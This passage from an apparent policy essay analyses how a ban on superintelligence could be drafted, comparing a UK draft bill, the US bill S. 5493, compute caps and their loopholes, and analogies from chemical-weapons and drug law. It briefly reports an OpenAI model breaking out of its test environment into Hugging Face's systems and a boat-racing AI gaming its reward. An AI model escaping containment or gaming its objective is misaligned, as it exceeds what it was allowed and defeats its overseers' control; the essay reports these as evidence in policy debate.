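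The rules would come from clause 13, which would require the Home Secretary to make regulations prescribing precautions against material improvements in the precursor skills. The precautions would have to include filtering training data, not rewarding these skills during training, and managing other abilities that could carry over into them. The regulations could also name tests and set thresholds, such as a score on a hacking test. A score above the threshold would be evidence of a material improvement, but not conclusive, so the court would still have to ask whether an expert would consider the increase meaningful.

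These thresholds would therefore be less firm than a speed limit, because a developer could exceed one and still be innocent, or stay below it and still be guilty. In Kaplow's terms, the regulations would settle some of the law's content in advance and leave the rest to the court.

Before making the regulations, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament a written assessment explaining how a project could improve a dangerous skill, how each precaution would help, and why the precautions were strict enough but no stricter than necessary. The Home Secretary would have to review this assessment at least every six months. Ministers would also have to keep the regulations under review, but with no set deadline. Most changes could take effect quickly because regulations under the bill would normally become law unless Parliament objected. Adding a new precursor skill would require a vote in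 both Houses.

The draft would come into force three months after becoming law, but it sets no deadline for the regulations that list the precursor skills or prescribe the precautions. A skill does not legally count as a precursor until regulations list it. Until ministers make the regulations, developers would face the main offence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, without detailed rules to follow. A government that disliked the law could delay the regulations for a long time, although campaigners could ask a court to make ministers carry out their duty.

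### One developer's route through the bill

Suppose a London company trains a model to find and repair software faults. Its engineers test the model on an isolated network of 100 machines. Before the training run it could break into 12 of them without human help, and afterwards it can break into 31. In this hypothetical, the regulations treat an increase of ten or more machines on this test as evidence of a material improvement.

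The company did not intend to improve the model's hacking, so the intentional offence probably does not apply. It might have applied if the company had planned to sell the model to security firms that break into their clients' networks to find weaknesses. The purpose of the training would then have been to improve hacking, and the benefit to the clients would be no defence.

To convict the company of recklessness, prosecutors would have to show that the improvement was material. The increase of 19 machines is well above the threshold, but the company could call an expert to testify that the test machines had old flaws no longer present in most real networks. If the court still found the improvement material, clause 8 would require it to presume a substantial risk that the company's work could develop or facilitate a superintelligence. Prosecutors would not have to show that the model was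 close to being able to defeat the police or the army.

The bill requires proof of a material improvement, which experts can dispute, whereas a similar presumption in the MIRI draft treaty requires proof only of the amount of training. The bill does not specify whether the company could rebut the presumption. British courts would probably allow it to, because they have interpreted similar provisions narrowly to protect the presumption of innocence. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a drugs case, the House of Lords was willing to read such a provision as requiring the defendant only to raise some evidence, which the prosecution then had to disprove.

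The court would also ask whether a reasonable developer with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have gone ahead. If the company had ignored a relevant precaution, for example by leaving hacking manuals in the training data, that would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. Following every precaution would not guarantee an acquittal. The court would still have to consider whether the company had taken additional precautions, could have foreseen the risk, or had ignored warnings or test results.

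Suppose the company had followed all the regulations, but a test halfway through training showed the model breaking into 22 machines, and the engineers carried on. One jury might decide that a careful developer would have stopped. Another might decide that carrying on was normal, because any model that gets better at repairing software will also get somewhat better at attacking it. The regulations would not settle the question, and the company would have no earlier cases to consult.

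The draft also defines a material improvement as a meaningful increase in "the AI system's capacity" without giving a baseline for comparison. The example avoids this problem because the company started with an existing model and could compare the results before and after. A company training a new model from scratch starts with a system that cannot hack at all. Under a literal reading, nearly any capable new model would be a material improvement, even if it was worse at hacking than models that anyone could download. Regulations could fix this by naming a baseline, such as the best model available on a certain date, and such a rule would be much more useful here than a general phrase.

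The company could also report the result itself. Clause 23 would require ministers to create a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution does not stop developers from disclosing accidents. This would partly correct a fault in S. 5493, whose recklessness offence gives companies a reason not to test their models. Only developers who had taken certain precautions could benefit from the scheme. A company that did not report would risk conviction, after which it could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally order the model destroyed.

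### Suspension notices and emergency directions

A trial would probably come long after the training had finished, so the bill also lets the Home Secretary intervene earlier. Under clause 26, she could issue a suspension notice if she reasonably believed that someone had broken or was likely to break the law, and that continuing the activity would create a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. The notice would state which activity or equipment it covered and how long the suspension would last.

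Clause 29 goes further, because it applies even to companies that have done nothing wrong. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction if she reasonably believed that a precursor skill in a company's model had reached or was approaching a dangerous level, and that a direction was necessary to prevent or reduce the risk. In the example, she could stop the training after the test that showed 22 machines, without waiting for anyone to decide whether the company had been reckless. Disobeying a direction would be an offence with a maximum sentence of two years.

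These powers turn the standard into a precise order for one company, as an American injunction would, but a minister issues the order instead of a judge. This is faster and depends more on the minister's judgement. An emergency direction lasts at most six months, and she can renew it only after reviewing it and giving Parliament her reasons. A suspension notice has no maximum length and no such renewal procedure, so a minister who wanted to avoid explaining herself to Parliament might prefer one. The draft gives companies no right of appeal against either, so a company would have to ask a court for judicial review, in which judges normally consider whether a decision was lawful and rational, not whether they would have made the same one.

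### Starting with principles

The bill would set the standard first and add rules under it over time. *From Principles to Rules*, by Jonas Schuett and co-authors, recommends a similar order for regulating the most advanced AI. Governments would begin by requiring developers to follow broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", while regulators and independent experts closely monitored how they did so. Meanwhile, governments would urgently build up their own expertise, then replace many of the principles with specific rules as they learned which safety measures worked. Some requirements could be rules from the beginning.

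They recommended starting with principles because a detailed rule can go out of date quickly and encourage companies to tick boxes. A regulator that does not know which precautions work may also do better by judging a company's plan than by writing its own. But they based the recommendation on seven assumptions and acknowledged that governments might need more rules if they were wrong.

Several of the assumptions fit a ban well. The risks are still poorly understood and changing fast, and companies' incentives still differ from the public interest. The assumption that developers can cope with legal uncertainty is more doubtful. A large company can employ lawyers and negotiate with a regulator over what "safe and secure" requires, but its engineers may be less willing to take part if a wrong guess could send them to prison. The proposal also assumes that developers are the best people to invent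 new safety practices. That is a good reason to give them freedom in work that the law permits, but a weaker one under a ban, where developers mainly need to know when to stop.

Schuett and his co-authors proposed to regulate systems that companies would keep building. If a principle turned out to be too vague, the regulator could see the results and write a better rule the following year. But under a ban on superintelligence, the first bad result might be irreversible. The precursor skills reduce this problem because officials could learn from models that are better at hacking but cannot yet overpower anyone. Whether officials would learn fast enough depends on how quickly those skills lead to something worse, which nobody knows.

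### Compute as a first filter

Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who both worked on that proposal, also co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which gives compute a much smaller role than MIRI does. The three recommend using training compute only to identify models that deserve further attention. Like Aguirre, they see compute as only an indirect sign of risk, and they call it a "very imperfect proxy". In their scheme, a large training run would lead to more scrutiny and basic precautions such as better security. Whether the developer then had to pause or add further safeguards would depend on tests of the model's capabilities.

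Ideally, companies would base these decisions on risk itself, meaning the probability and severity of harm. Other industries do this. American aviation rules allow a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour for a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year. Estimates of the risk from AI are still too unreliable for companies to depend on, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using them mainly to help choose capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out how a model could cause harm, and identify the capability at which the risk would become too high. Risk estimates could also inform a particular decision directly, but should not be the only basis for it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators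 are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Under clause 13 of the UK bill, the Home Secretary's assessment would have to describe how a project could lead to a dangerous skill and explain why the chosen precautions are adequate. It would not have to state how much risk is acceptable, so successive ministers could set very different thresholds from the same evidence.

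MIRI would object that capability tests come after at least some of the training. Koessler and colleagues do not fully avoid this problem. Officials could use a compute filter to decide which runs to watch, but if a model became dangerous between two tests, the second would detect it too late. Their approach is safer if dangerous skills develop gradually. If those skills can appear without warning, MIRI's is safer, though either way it would prohibit many more harmless models.

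Governments have followed these recommendations only in part. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues praised the EU's AI Act and an American executive order for using compute mainly as a filter, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical specialists, the sort of expertise that *From Principles to Rules* recommended governments build, but it has no legal power to make companies cooperate. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain still had no legislation on the safety of frontier AI.

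The committee identified ten gaps, including the absence of agreed risk thresholds and the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment. It recommended specific rules for known risks and a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Such a law would be layered, but it would regulate AI instead of banning superintelligence. Clauses 26 and 29 of Sobel's bill would supply the missing power to stop a project, and the government could adopt something like them without accepting the ban.

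### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best-known example of a layered ban. Its 193 member states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The treaty defines these weapons by purpose rather than with a list. It covers any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose such as industry, medicine or research, and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this standard the general purpose criterion.

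The treaty also has three lists of named chemicals, called schedules, which tell governments and companies what they must declare and what inspectors may visit. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics and armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. A factory that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year must be declared. A chemical company can therefore look up most of its duties without having to decide what counts as a chemical weapon.

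The broad ban has covered chemicals that the lists left out. Chlorine is on none of the lists, because water companies and factories use so much of it that declaring it all would be impractical. Using it as a weapon is still illegal, and international investigators concluded that the Syrian air force did so in 2018. In the same year, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The schedules did not include Novichoks, but the attack clearly broke the treaty. Member states added them to Schedule 1 in 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. A treaty that banned only the listed chemicals would have left Novichoks legal for more than two years after the attack.

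This is good evidence that layering can close the gaps in a list, but weaker evidence that it would work for superintelligence. A chemist can identify sarin in a sample, whereas the UK bill lists abilities, such as hacking and manipulation, that people have to test for and can argue about. Diplomats wrote the schedules after decades of experience with chemical weapons. In both of the 2018 cases, the attack had already happened when the general standard was used to establish that it was illegal. Doing so supported sanctions and helped deter others, but it would not help much after a superintelligence had overpowered the government.

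The treaty also exempts peaceful purposes, so a hospital can lawfully keep nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical, to treat cancer. Under the UK bill, a beneficial purpose is no defence to the intentional offence. ControlAI's reason is that an AI system might act against its developer's wishes, whereas a toxic chemical stays in its container if its owner has good intentions. But without an exemption for peaceful purposes, the bill has to rely more on words such as "material" and "reasonable" to keep harmless work legal.

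### Vagueness and paperwork

A critic could say that a layered ban has the disadvantages of both rules and standards. The London company has to filter its data, run the official tests and keep records to comply with the detailed rules. It still has to pay lawyers to predict what a jury will consider reasonable under the broad ban.

In the invented figures used earlier to compare costs, 100 decisions cost $60m under the rule and $225m under the standard. If developers had to pay for both, the total would be $285m. This is probably too high, because the regulations would make some cases easier to predict. But the layered law would be cheaper than the standard alone only if the rules saved more on advice and disputes than they cost to write and follow.

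They could save that much if following the rules gave some developers complete protection, which lawyers call a safe harbour. Suppose 80 of the 100 decisions concerned projects far from any danger, and those developers needed only to check the rules. The total would fall to $105m, because the standard would add costs to only the other 20 decisions. That is $45m more than the rule alone, but the extra money would pay for the standard to cover the 20 projects where an unforeseen danger is most likely.

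British law on workplace safety has something close to this arrangement. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 sets a standard, requiring employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regulator issues approved codes of practice beneath it. An employer who breaks a code must prove that it complied with the law in some other way. The regulator advises that an employer who follows the code has done enough on the matters it covers. Sobel's bill similarly makes breaking the regulations strong evidence of recklessness, but it does not treat following them as enough to comply with the law.

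The omission is understandable for the most advanced developers. If following the regulations protected them from prosecution, they could work up to the limits, and they would find new techniques faster than ministers could add them to the regulations. The omission makes much less sense for a company building a spam filter. The draft defines an AI system as one that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers have not fully specified, which covers much ordinary software. Clause 13 exempts nobody, though it requires the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk.

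A compute filter like the one Koessler and colleagues describe would solve most of this problem. Developers below the filter could have a safe harbour, while those above it would follow the regulations and remain subject to the standard. Officials would have to lower the filter if smaller models became dangerous, and they could still stop an alarming project below it with a suspension notice or emergency direction. The critic's objection is therefore a good one against the current bill, which leaves small developers with nearly as much uncertainty as large ones. It is much less convincing against a version that limits the uncertainty to the few companies closest to superintelligence, since they can most easily afford lawyers.

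## The case that no definition will work

Some opponents of a ban think that neither rules, standards nor a combination of the two can work, because nobody can say what superintelligence is. A rule needs a numerical threshold, and nobody knows at what number the danger starts. A standard needs a court that can recognise a superintelligence, and the experts who would advise the court disagree about what one is. They also argue that the abilities that would make a system dangerous are largely the ones that make it useful. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help the bank repair them or help a thief exploit them. A definition broad enough to cover the danger would therefore outlaw products that people already rely on, while a narrower one might miss the danger until it was too late.

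### Banning something that does not exist

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University about the social and economic effects of AI, sees no test that separates today's systems from superintelligent ones, or ordinary research from research that leads to superintelligence. He was replying, in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, to an earlier article in which Andrea Miotti called for a treaty against superintelligence. Kaplan regards intelligence as a subjective judgement, like beauty or virtue. Psychologists recognise many kinds, including musical and interpersonal, and some may be impossible to measure. Passing the bar exam doesn't show that a machine can practise law, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Kaplan concludes that the only effective ban would stop all related research and take the most advanced systems off the market.

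His point about measurement is an argument against any definition that compares machines with people. It is a weaker argument against a definition based on danger. Whether a system could disable an army does not depend on whether intelligence is one thing or many, and the UK bill doesn't mention human performance.

Legislators can also ban things that do not exist. In 2001 the UK Parliament made it a crime to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation, although nobody had cloned a human being. Parliament could describe the step it wanted to prevent, and any doctor would know whether they were taking it. A developer has no equivalent step to avoid, because a training run that produces a superintelligence might look much like the previous run. This is a better reason to doubt that a definition will work than the fact that nobody has built a superintelligence yet.

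MIRI and Hernandez have similar worries about definitions but conclude that the law needs a precise threshold. A compute cap like MIRI's does not require a definition of superintelligence, so Kaplan's argument shows at most that no definition would let a law ban superintelligence while sparing most useful AI.

Kaplan thinks that sacrifice is absurd because he doesn't believe in the danger. He argues that computers have no goals of their own and that self-improvement always reaches a limit. For example, a programmer can cut a browser's page-loading time from ten seconds to a tenth of a second, but can never make the page arrive before the user asks for it. That shows that a limit exists, but not whether AI's limit is below human ability or far above it. Both arguments are against having a ban at all, and would apply even to a perfectly drafted one.

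### Schlangen's critique of S. 5493

Del Schlangen's article in Reason, published on 19 November 2026, examines the wording of the American bill, S. 5493. Casar thought a ban on recursive self-improvement might even win Republican support, and when an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the bill. But the bill never defines recursive self-improvement. The closest it comes is a precursor, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

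The missing definition matters because, as Kaplan points out, programs have translated and improved other programs since the early days of computing. Drafters can be more precise, though. Under the UK bill's test for automated research, a court would at least know to ask about human approval.

Schlangen's best evidence is the press release announcing the bill, in which the sponsors said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursors, and either one is enough to make a system illegal. By the sponsors' account, then, the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies already have. The sponsors could reply that they used "automate" loosely, but they would then be admitting that they overstated the danger.

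A court would give the text of the statute far more weight than a press release, and the text contains a reason to read the precursors narrowly. The bill would pause advanced systems and then let companies with charters build them. If nearly every advanced model were already illegal, the new department would have little to charter. Judges usually avoid reading one part of a statute in a way that makes another part pointless, so they might decide that "automate" means doing all the research. But a company could not be sure of this until a court ruled.

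Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This is more serious because the precursors are broad. After the sponsors' statement, an executive could hardly claim that nobody had warned her that a frontier model might automate research. The prosecution and defence would argue mainly about whether the model really had the trait and whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead.

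His more general complaint is that the bill bans systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. This is less persuasive, because the law already bans some things for the harm they could do, such as keeping explosives at home.

### Testing the definition on the models of late 2026

The leading models of late 2026 already have some of the abilities that worry the sponsors. They speed up AI research, which METR gave as the main reason Anthropic's models were improving faster. According to Kaplan, an OpenAI model undergoing a security test broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. He adds that Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found more than 10,000 severe software flaws within hours, though he suspects that many were the same flaw in different forms. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent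 AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's Astra model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

The models also have limitations. In August, about three-quarters of Anthropic's internal research and development work still needed people or closer supervision, though part of that may reflect caution rather than inability. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, whereas much of research is deciding what to work on. The OpenAI model was also a long way from being able to overpower a government, since Hugging Face detected its intrusion and both companies then fixed the flaws it had used.

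| Test | Reading | Would it cover these models? |
|---|---|---|
| Matches people across "a broad range" of domains (sponsors' summary) | Many different fields | Yes |
| Same | Nearly all mental work | No |
| Beats people in most domains or tasks (introduced bill) | Depends on the list of tasks | Unclear |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | Any | No, on this evidence |
| Shows one precursor trait | Hacking into computers | Yes |

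Under the sponsors' summary, whether the models are superintelligent depends on what "a broad range" means. If it means many different fields, they are, because they match most people at programming, legal exams, finding security flaws and much else. If it means nearly everything people do by thinking, including running a laboratory or a legal practice for a year, they are not. The summary also covers a system that someone "can easily" modify to reach the required level, so a company might not avoid the ban by training its model to refuse certain tasks.

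The introduced bill replaces "a broad range" with "most", which requires someone to choose a list of tasks, even though it sounds more exact. Suppose a model beats specialists at 80% of short tasks with checkable answers and 20% of long, open-ended ones. It would win 62 out of 100 on a list of 70 short tasks and 30 long ones, making it a superintelligence, but only 38 on a list of 30 short tasks and 70 long ones. Whoever writes the list therefore decides whether the model is legal.

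For S. 5493 this hardly matters now, because the hacking precursor would ban the models anyway. Schlangen therefore seems right about the bill, at least on a natural reading. The broader claim that no definition can work is weaker, since the definition based on danger gives a fairly clear answer. As models improved, courts would need that answer more but find it harder to reach.

### The word in official use

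The word "superintelligence" is becoming less useful to drafters. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Some agencies were still saying "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By then the White House had launched a competition for children to explore "super intelligence", presumably meaning AI in general rather than machines that could destroy humanity.

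S. 5493 defines "superintelligence", so Trump's order does not directly change the word's meaning there. A law that left the word undefined would be more exposed to the change, because courts usually give undefined words their ordinary meaning at the time the law passed. If officials and the public had come to use "superintelligence" for chatbots and spam filters, a ban on it could in theory cover them all. A court would probably avoid that result by considering the law's purpose, but it could learn little from the word itself. Diplomats would have a similar problem. Sanders and Trump now use the word for different things, and Roll Call reports that Sanders urged Trump to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on limits that include a ban on superintelligence.

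A change in the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" could affect even a law that defines the term. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who put irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle, car and mailbox. The statutory definition of a chemical weapon seemed to cover this. The Supreme Court refused to apply it, mainly to avoid intruding on ordinary state criminal law, but also because people wouldn't normally describe what she did as using a chemical weapon. A judge could similarly use the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" to keep S. 5493 from covering modest systems. That would be much harder if the word had come to mean AI in general.

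### Laws with unclear edges

Supporters of a ban can answer that unclear definitions are common in criminal law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts "in restraint of trade", with penalties of up to ten years in prison, although almost every contract restrains trade a little. The Supreme Court upheld the Act's criminal use in *Nash v. United States* (1913), reasoning that the law often makes people judge a question of degree at their own risk. Prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for clear offences such as price fixing. The Act has worked as a criminal law partly because courts spent decades turning its ban on such offences into something close to a rule, and they might not have that long to clarify a ban on superintelligence.

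The Constitution also limits how vague a criminal law can be. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down as too vague part of a law that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes posing "a serious potential risk" of injury. The justices had tried to settle the meaning of that phrase in four earlier cases. To apply it, judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court distinguished this from laws under which a jury judges the risk of something a person actually did.

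This distinction suggests that some parts of S. 5493 would hold up better in court than others. A jury could look at what a model did and decide whether it had hacked into a computer. But to decide whether some other ability "could lead to" superintelligence, a court would have to imagine years of future research, which is much closer to the exercise that failed in *Johnson*.

Another reply is that the sponsors may want to cover some existing systems. Their case for the bill relies heavily on incidents involving current models, and some of the people who build such models support it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is an "existential catastrophe". Roll Call reports that Casar told reporters the bill would not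 pause all AI systems, but that is consistent with banning the most advanced ones. If the sponsors intend this, they should say so in the bill, because owners of existing models would need to know whether to delete them.

Most of Schlangen's objections concern wording that Congress could amend. It could define recursive self-improvement by the amount of human approval involved, make the six precursors a closed list, and specify how good at hacking a model must be. Congress would still have to decide where to set each limit, but legislators face that difficulty whenever they regulate something that varies by degree, and it does not make a definition impossible.

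### What opponents would do instead

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objects to the bill's aim more than its wording. ITIF (2026) calls the bill a "sweeping ban on future advances", and ITIF president Daniel Castro argues that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative. He wants Congress to do more to support safety research, testing and security work while development continues. He also expects China to keep building advanced AI, so he argues that an American ban would give up the country's lead without removing the danger. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic ban would take effect whether or not any were reached.

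Kaplan would regulate what people may do with AI and have independent experts monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. An article in Common Dreams agrees with Sanders and Casar that AI is advancing faster than public safeguards, but proposes enforceable limits on what AI agents are authorized to do, mandatory incident reporting, and independent evaluation before deployment. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask why legislators should panic when they could use existing laws, and suggest that the companies' finances could be the real reason for a slowdown.

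These proposals need definitions too, since somebody has to decide which systems are "more powerful" and what counts as an incident. But mistakes would usually have milder consequences than under a ban. A company that misunderstood a reporting duty might have to file a late report, whereas one that misunderstood S. 5493 could lose its charter and its executives could go to prison. For ordinary harms, this is a good argument for regulation over prohibition.

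This argument is less convincing for a system that could be dangerous before anyone sells it. Existing American computer crime law generally applies only when a person knowingly or intentionally breaks into a system, so if an AI agent does it unprompted, prosecutors may have nobody to charge. The Common Dreams article cites the Hugging Face breach as evidence for its proposals. Limits on the agent's authority might have prevented that breach, but an evaluation before deployment would have come too late, because OpenAI was still testing the model when it broke out.

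## Whether developers could evade the ban

A definition that looks clear must also withstand developers who want to evade it. Under a precise limit, they know exactly how far they can go, so many will stop just inside it. This may not matter. Danger rises fairly steadily with speed, so a driver who does 54 miles an hour under a limit of 55 is about as safe as the legislature wanted her to be. A training run just under MIRI's cap may also be about as safe as intended, because the cap has a wide safety margin.

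A safety margin helps much less if developers can get the forbidden result without using more of what the law measures. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exporting to China advanced AI chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its leading chips and sold the modified versions, the A800 and H800, in China. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train its V3 model. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, recounts that the Commerce Department closed this gap a year later, in October 2023, by banning the modified chips as well. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that if companies redesigned a chip around the new limit, she would control it "the very next day".

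The paper's title adapts a term from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would score them by racing. Instead, it drove in circles collecting bonuses. The points were a poor proxy for winning. Governance misspecification is the same failure in law, where a rule is a poor proxy for its goal.

A badly chosen definition can defeat a statute. In 1992 Congress made manufacturers of digital audio recorders pay royalties, but its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply because the Rio copied music only from hard drives. The judges acknowledged that any manufacturer could escape the Act by passing music through a computer first.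 Such gaps can take years to close. The Soviet Union did not agree to ban the weapon that the Outer Space Treaty had failed to cover until 1979, twelve years after the treaty.

### Ways around a compute cap

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations already gives companies some reason to train with less compute, or to appear to. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A ban would give developers a much stronger reason to do either. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several ways to build a more capable model without crossing a threshold, and proposes a way to count the missing compute in each case.

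A developer could try to split training into several runs. If a cap of 10^24 operations applied to each run separately, twelve successive runs of 9 × 10^23 would take one model past 10^25 without breaking it. The simplest answer is to add up all the training a model ever receives. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do this by treating everything a developer does to a model, from the start of its main training run, as work on the same model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines a training run broadly, but its limits apply to each run, and it does not specify whether successive runs on one model count together. Its hardware rules are more thorough, forbidding owners of small unmonitored sets of chips from networking them together or rotating them between sites to defeat monitoring.

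Total training compute is harder to track when a different company does the later training. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, as The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* explains. If a ban copied that provision, ten companies could each add 30% of the original compute, bringing the total to four times the original, without any of them exceeding the threshold.

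Pistillo and Villalobos would count further training once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one session or in total. They derive the figure from a scaling law in which a model's error at predicting text falls slowly as training compute rises. A 2% fall in error is about the smallest improvement they can distinguish from chance, and it takes 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). They exempt smaller amounts because adapting a model to a particular use typically takes less than 1% of its original training compute, and thousands of people do it. At the end of 2024, one online library held more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. But they also cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute, so a developer could make such improvements without exceeding the threshold.

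A small model can also learn from the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The small model, or student, benefits from the compute used to train the large one, its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar techniques can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. They suggest either regulating every student whose teacher was above the threshold or making the threshold ten times lower for students.

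Regulating every such student would be difficult under a ban like MIRI's, which lets people keep using existing models above the cap. The outputs of those models are all over the internet, so almost any new model trained on web pages would have learned something from one of them. A lower threshold for students seems more practical, though somebody would have to decide how much a model must learn from another to count as a student. Under the European Commission's narrower approach, a developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, but not the compute that trained the teacher or any compute used to produce publicly accessible data.

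The last weak point is inference, the computation done when people use the model. A model that makes many attempts at a problem, or reasons for longer, can match one with far more training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that can make repeated attempts. It finds that existing compute thresholds all ignore inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of a model's performance should include inference compute, because developers can trade it against training compute.

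Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting extra compute used to run a model as additional training compute. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. A model trained with 10^24 operations would normally use about 10^11 per request. If its developer let it use 10^14, the law would treat it as a model trained with 10^26. They expect cost to limit this kind of evasion, because a service that costs a thousand times more per answer is hard to sell to millions of people. That is less reassuring under a ban, because a developer using a model for its own AI research would not need customers. Aguirre's proposed speed limit for running models would restrict heavy use directly, but inspectors would have to monitor chips used to run models as well as those used to train them.

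All these provisions make a cap harder to evade, but they also make it less of a rule. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their conversion rates come from experiments not designed for the purpose. The Commission considers it unfeasible to list everything that counts, so it gives developers a standard, telling them to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer that reported 8 × 10^23 operations might have used 1.04 × 10^24.

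### Drugs designed to stay legal

Drug laws provide the longest record of people redesigning a product to escape a list. A chemist can change a few atoms in a banned drug and sell the result legally until the government bans that too. In 2014 the EU's early warning system recorded 101 new drugs, about two a week. Britain banned the stimulant mephedrone and a family of related chemicals in April 2010. Dealers were soon selling naphyrone, a similar stimulant just outside the ban's definition, and the government banned it in July.

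The United States tried to solve this problem with a standard. Under the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, prosecutors can treat an unlisted drug as illegal if it is meant for human consumption, its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a strictly controlled drug, and it has or is claimed to have a similar effect. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a drug called AET, finding the Act too vague in that case because scientists could not agree on how to judge similarity. Most other courts have upheld the Act, but in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the drug was illegal or knew the features that made it so.

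The Act has also been slow to produce anything like a rule, because juries decide whether a drug is substantially similar and one jury's answer does not bind the next. Prosecutors may therefore need the same chemists to prove the same point about the same drug in every trial. A ban on superintelligence that left "greatly accelerate" to juries could have this problem, and developers would learn little from each other's cases.

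In 2018 American officials tried a broader rule for fentanyl, a powerful opioid, banning all variants that differed from it in specified ways, including ones that nobody had made. The Government Accountability Office later found that law enforcement encounters with these variants had fallen by about 90%, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in the next two years. China controlled the same family in 2019, so the American rule may not account for the whole drop. Still, a rule that describes a family of products can apparently stop a good deal of redesign. It worked for fentanyl because chemists can say exactly which changes to a molecule are covered, which would be much harder for a family of training methods.

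Britain went further in the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which bans the supply of anything that affects a person's mental functioning by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act exempts alcohol, caffeine, nicotine, medicines and ordinary food. The Home Office's 2018 review found that shops had largely stopped selling the drugs, and that the share of adults under 60 who had used one in the past year had fallen from 0.7% to 0.4%, and from 2.6% to 1.2% among people aged 16 to 24. But use was already declining before the Act, street dealers took over much of the trade, and many homeless people continued to use the drugs.

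It was also unclear which substances the blanket ban covered. In 2016 ministers accepted scientific advice that the Act did not cover "poppers", a party drug, because they affect the brain only indirectly. Two years later the Court of Appeal held in a case about nitrous oxide that an indirect effect was enough, which put the legality of poppers in doubt again.

The British Act's main advantage over a list of banned products is that it makes new products illegal unless they are exempted. The whitelist in the MIRI draft works similarly for training runs above 10^22 operations. A developer who invents a way to get more from less compute cannot use it in a run of that size until officials approve it. The whitelist does not apply to smaller runs, so a developer could use the new technique in them without telling anyone.

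### Tax rules with a general standard behind them

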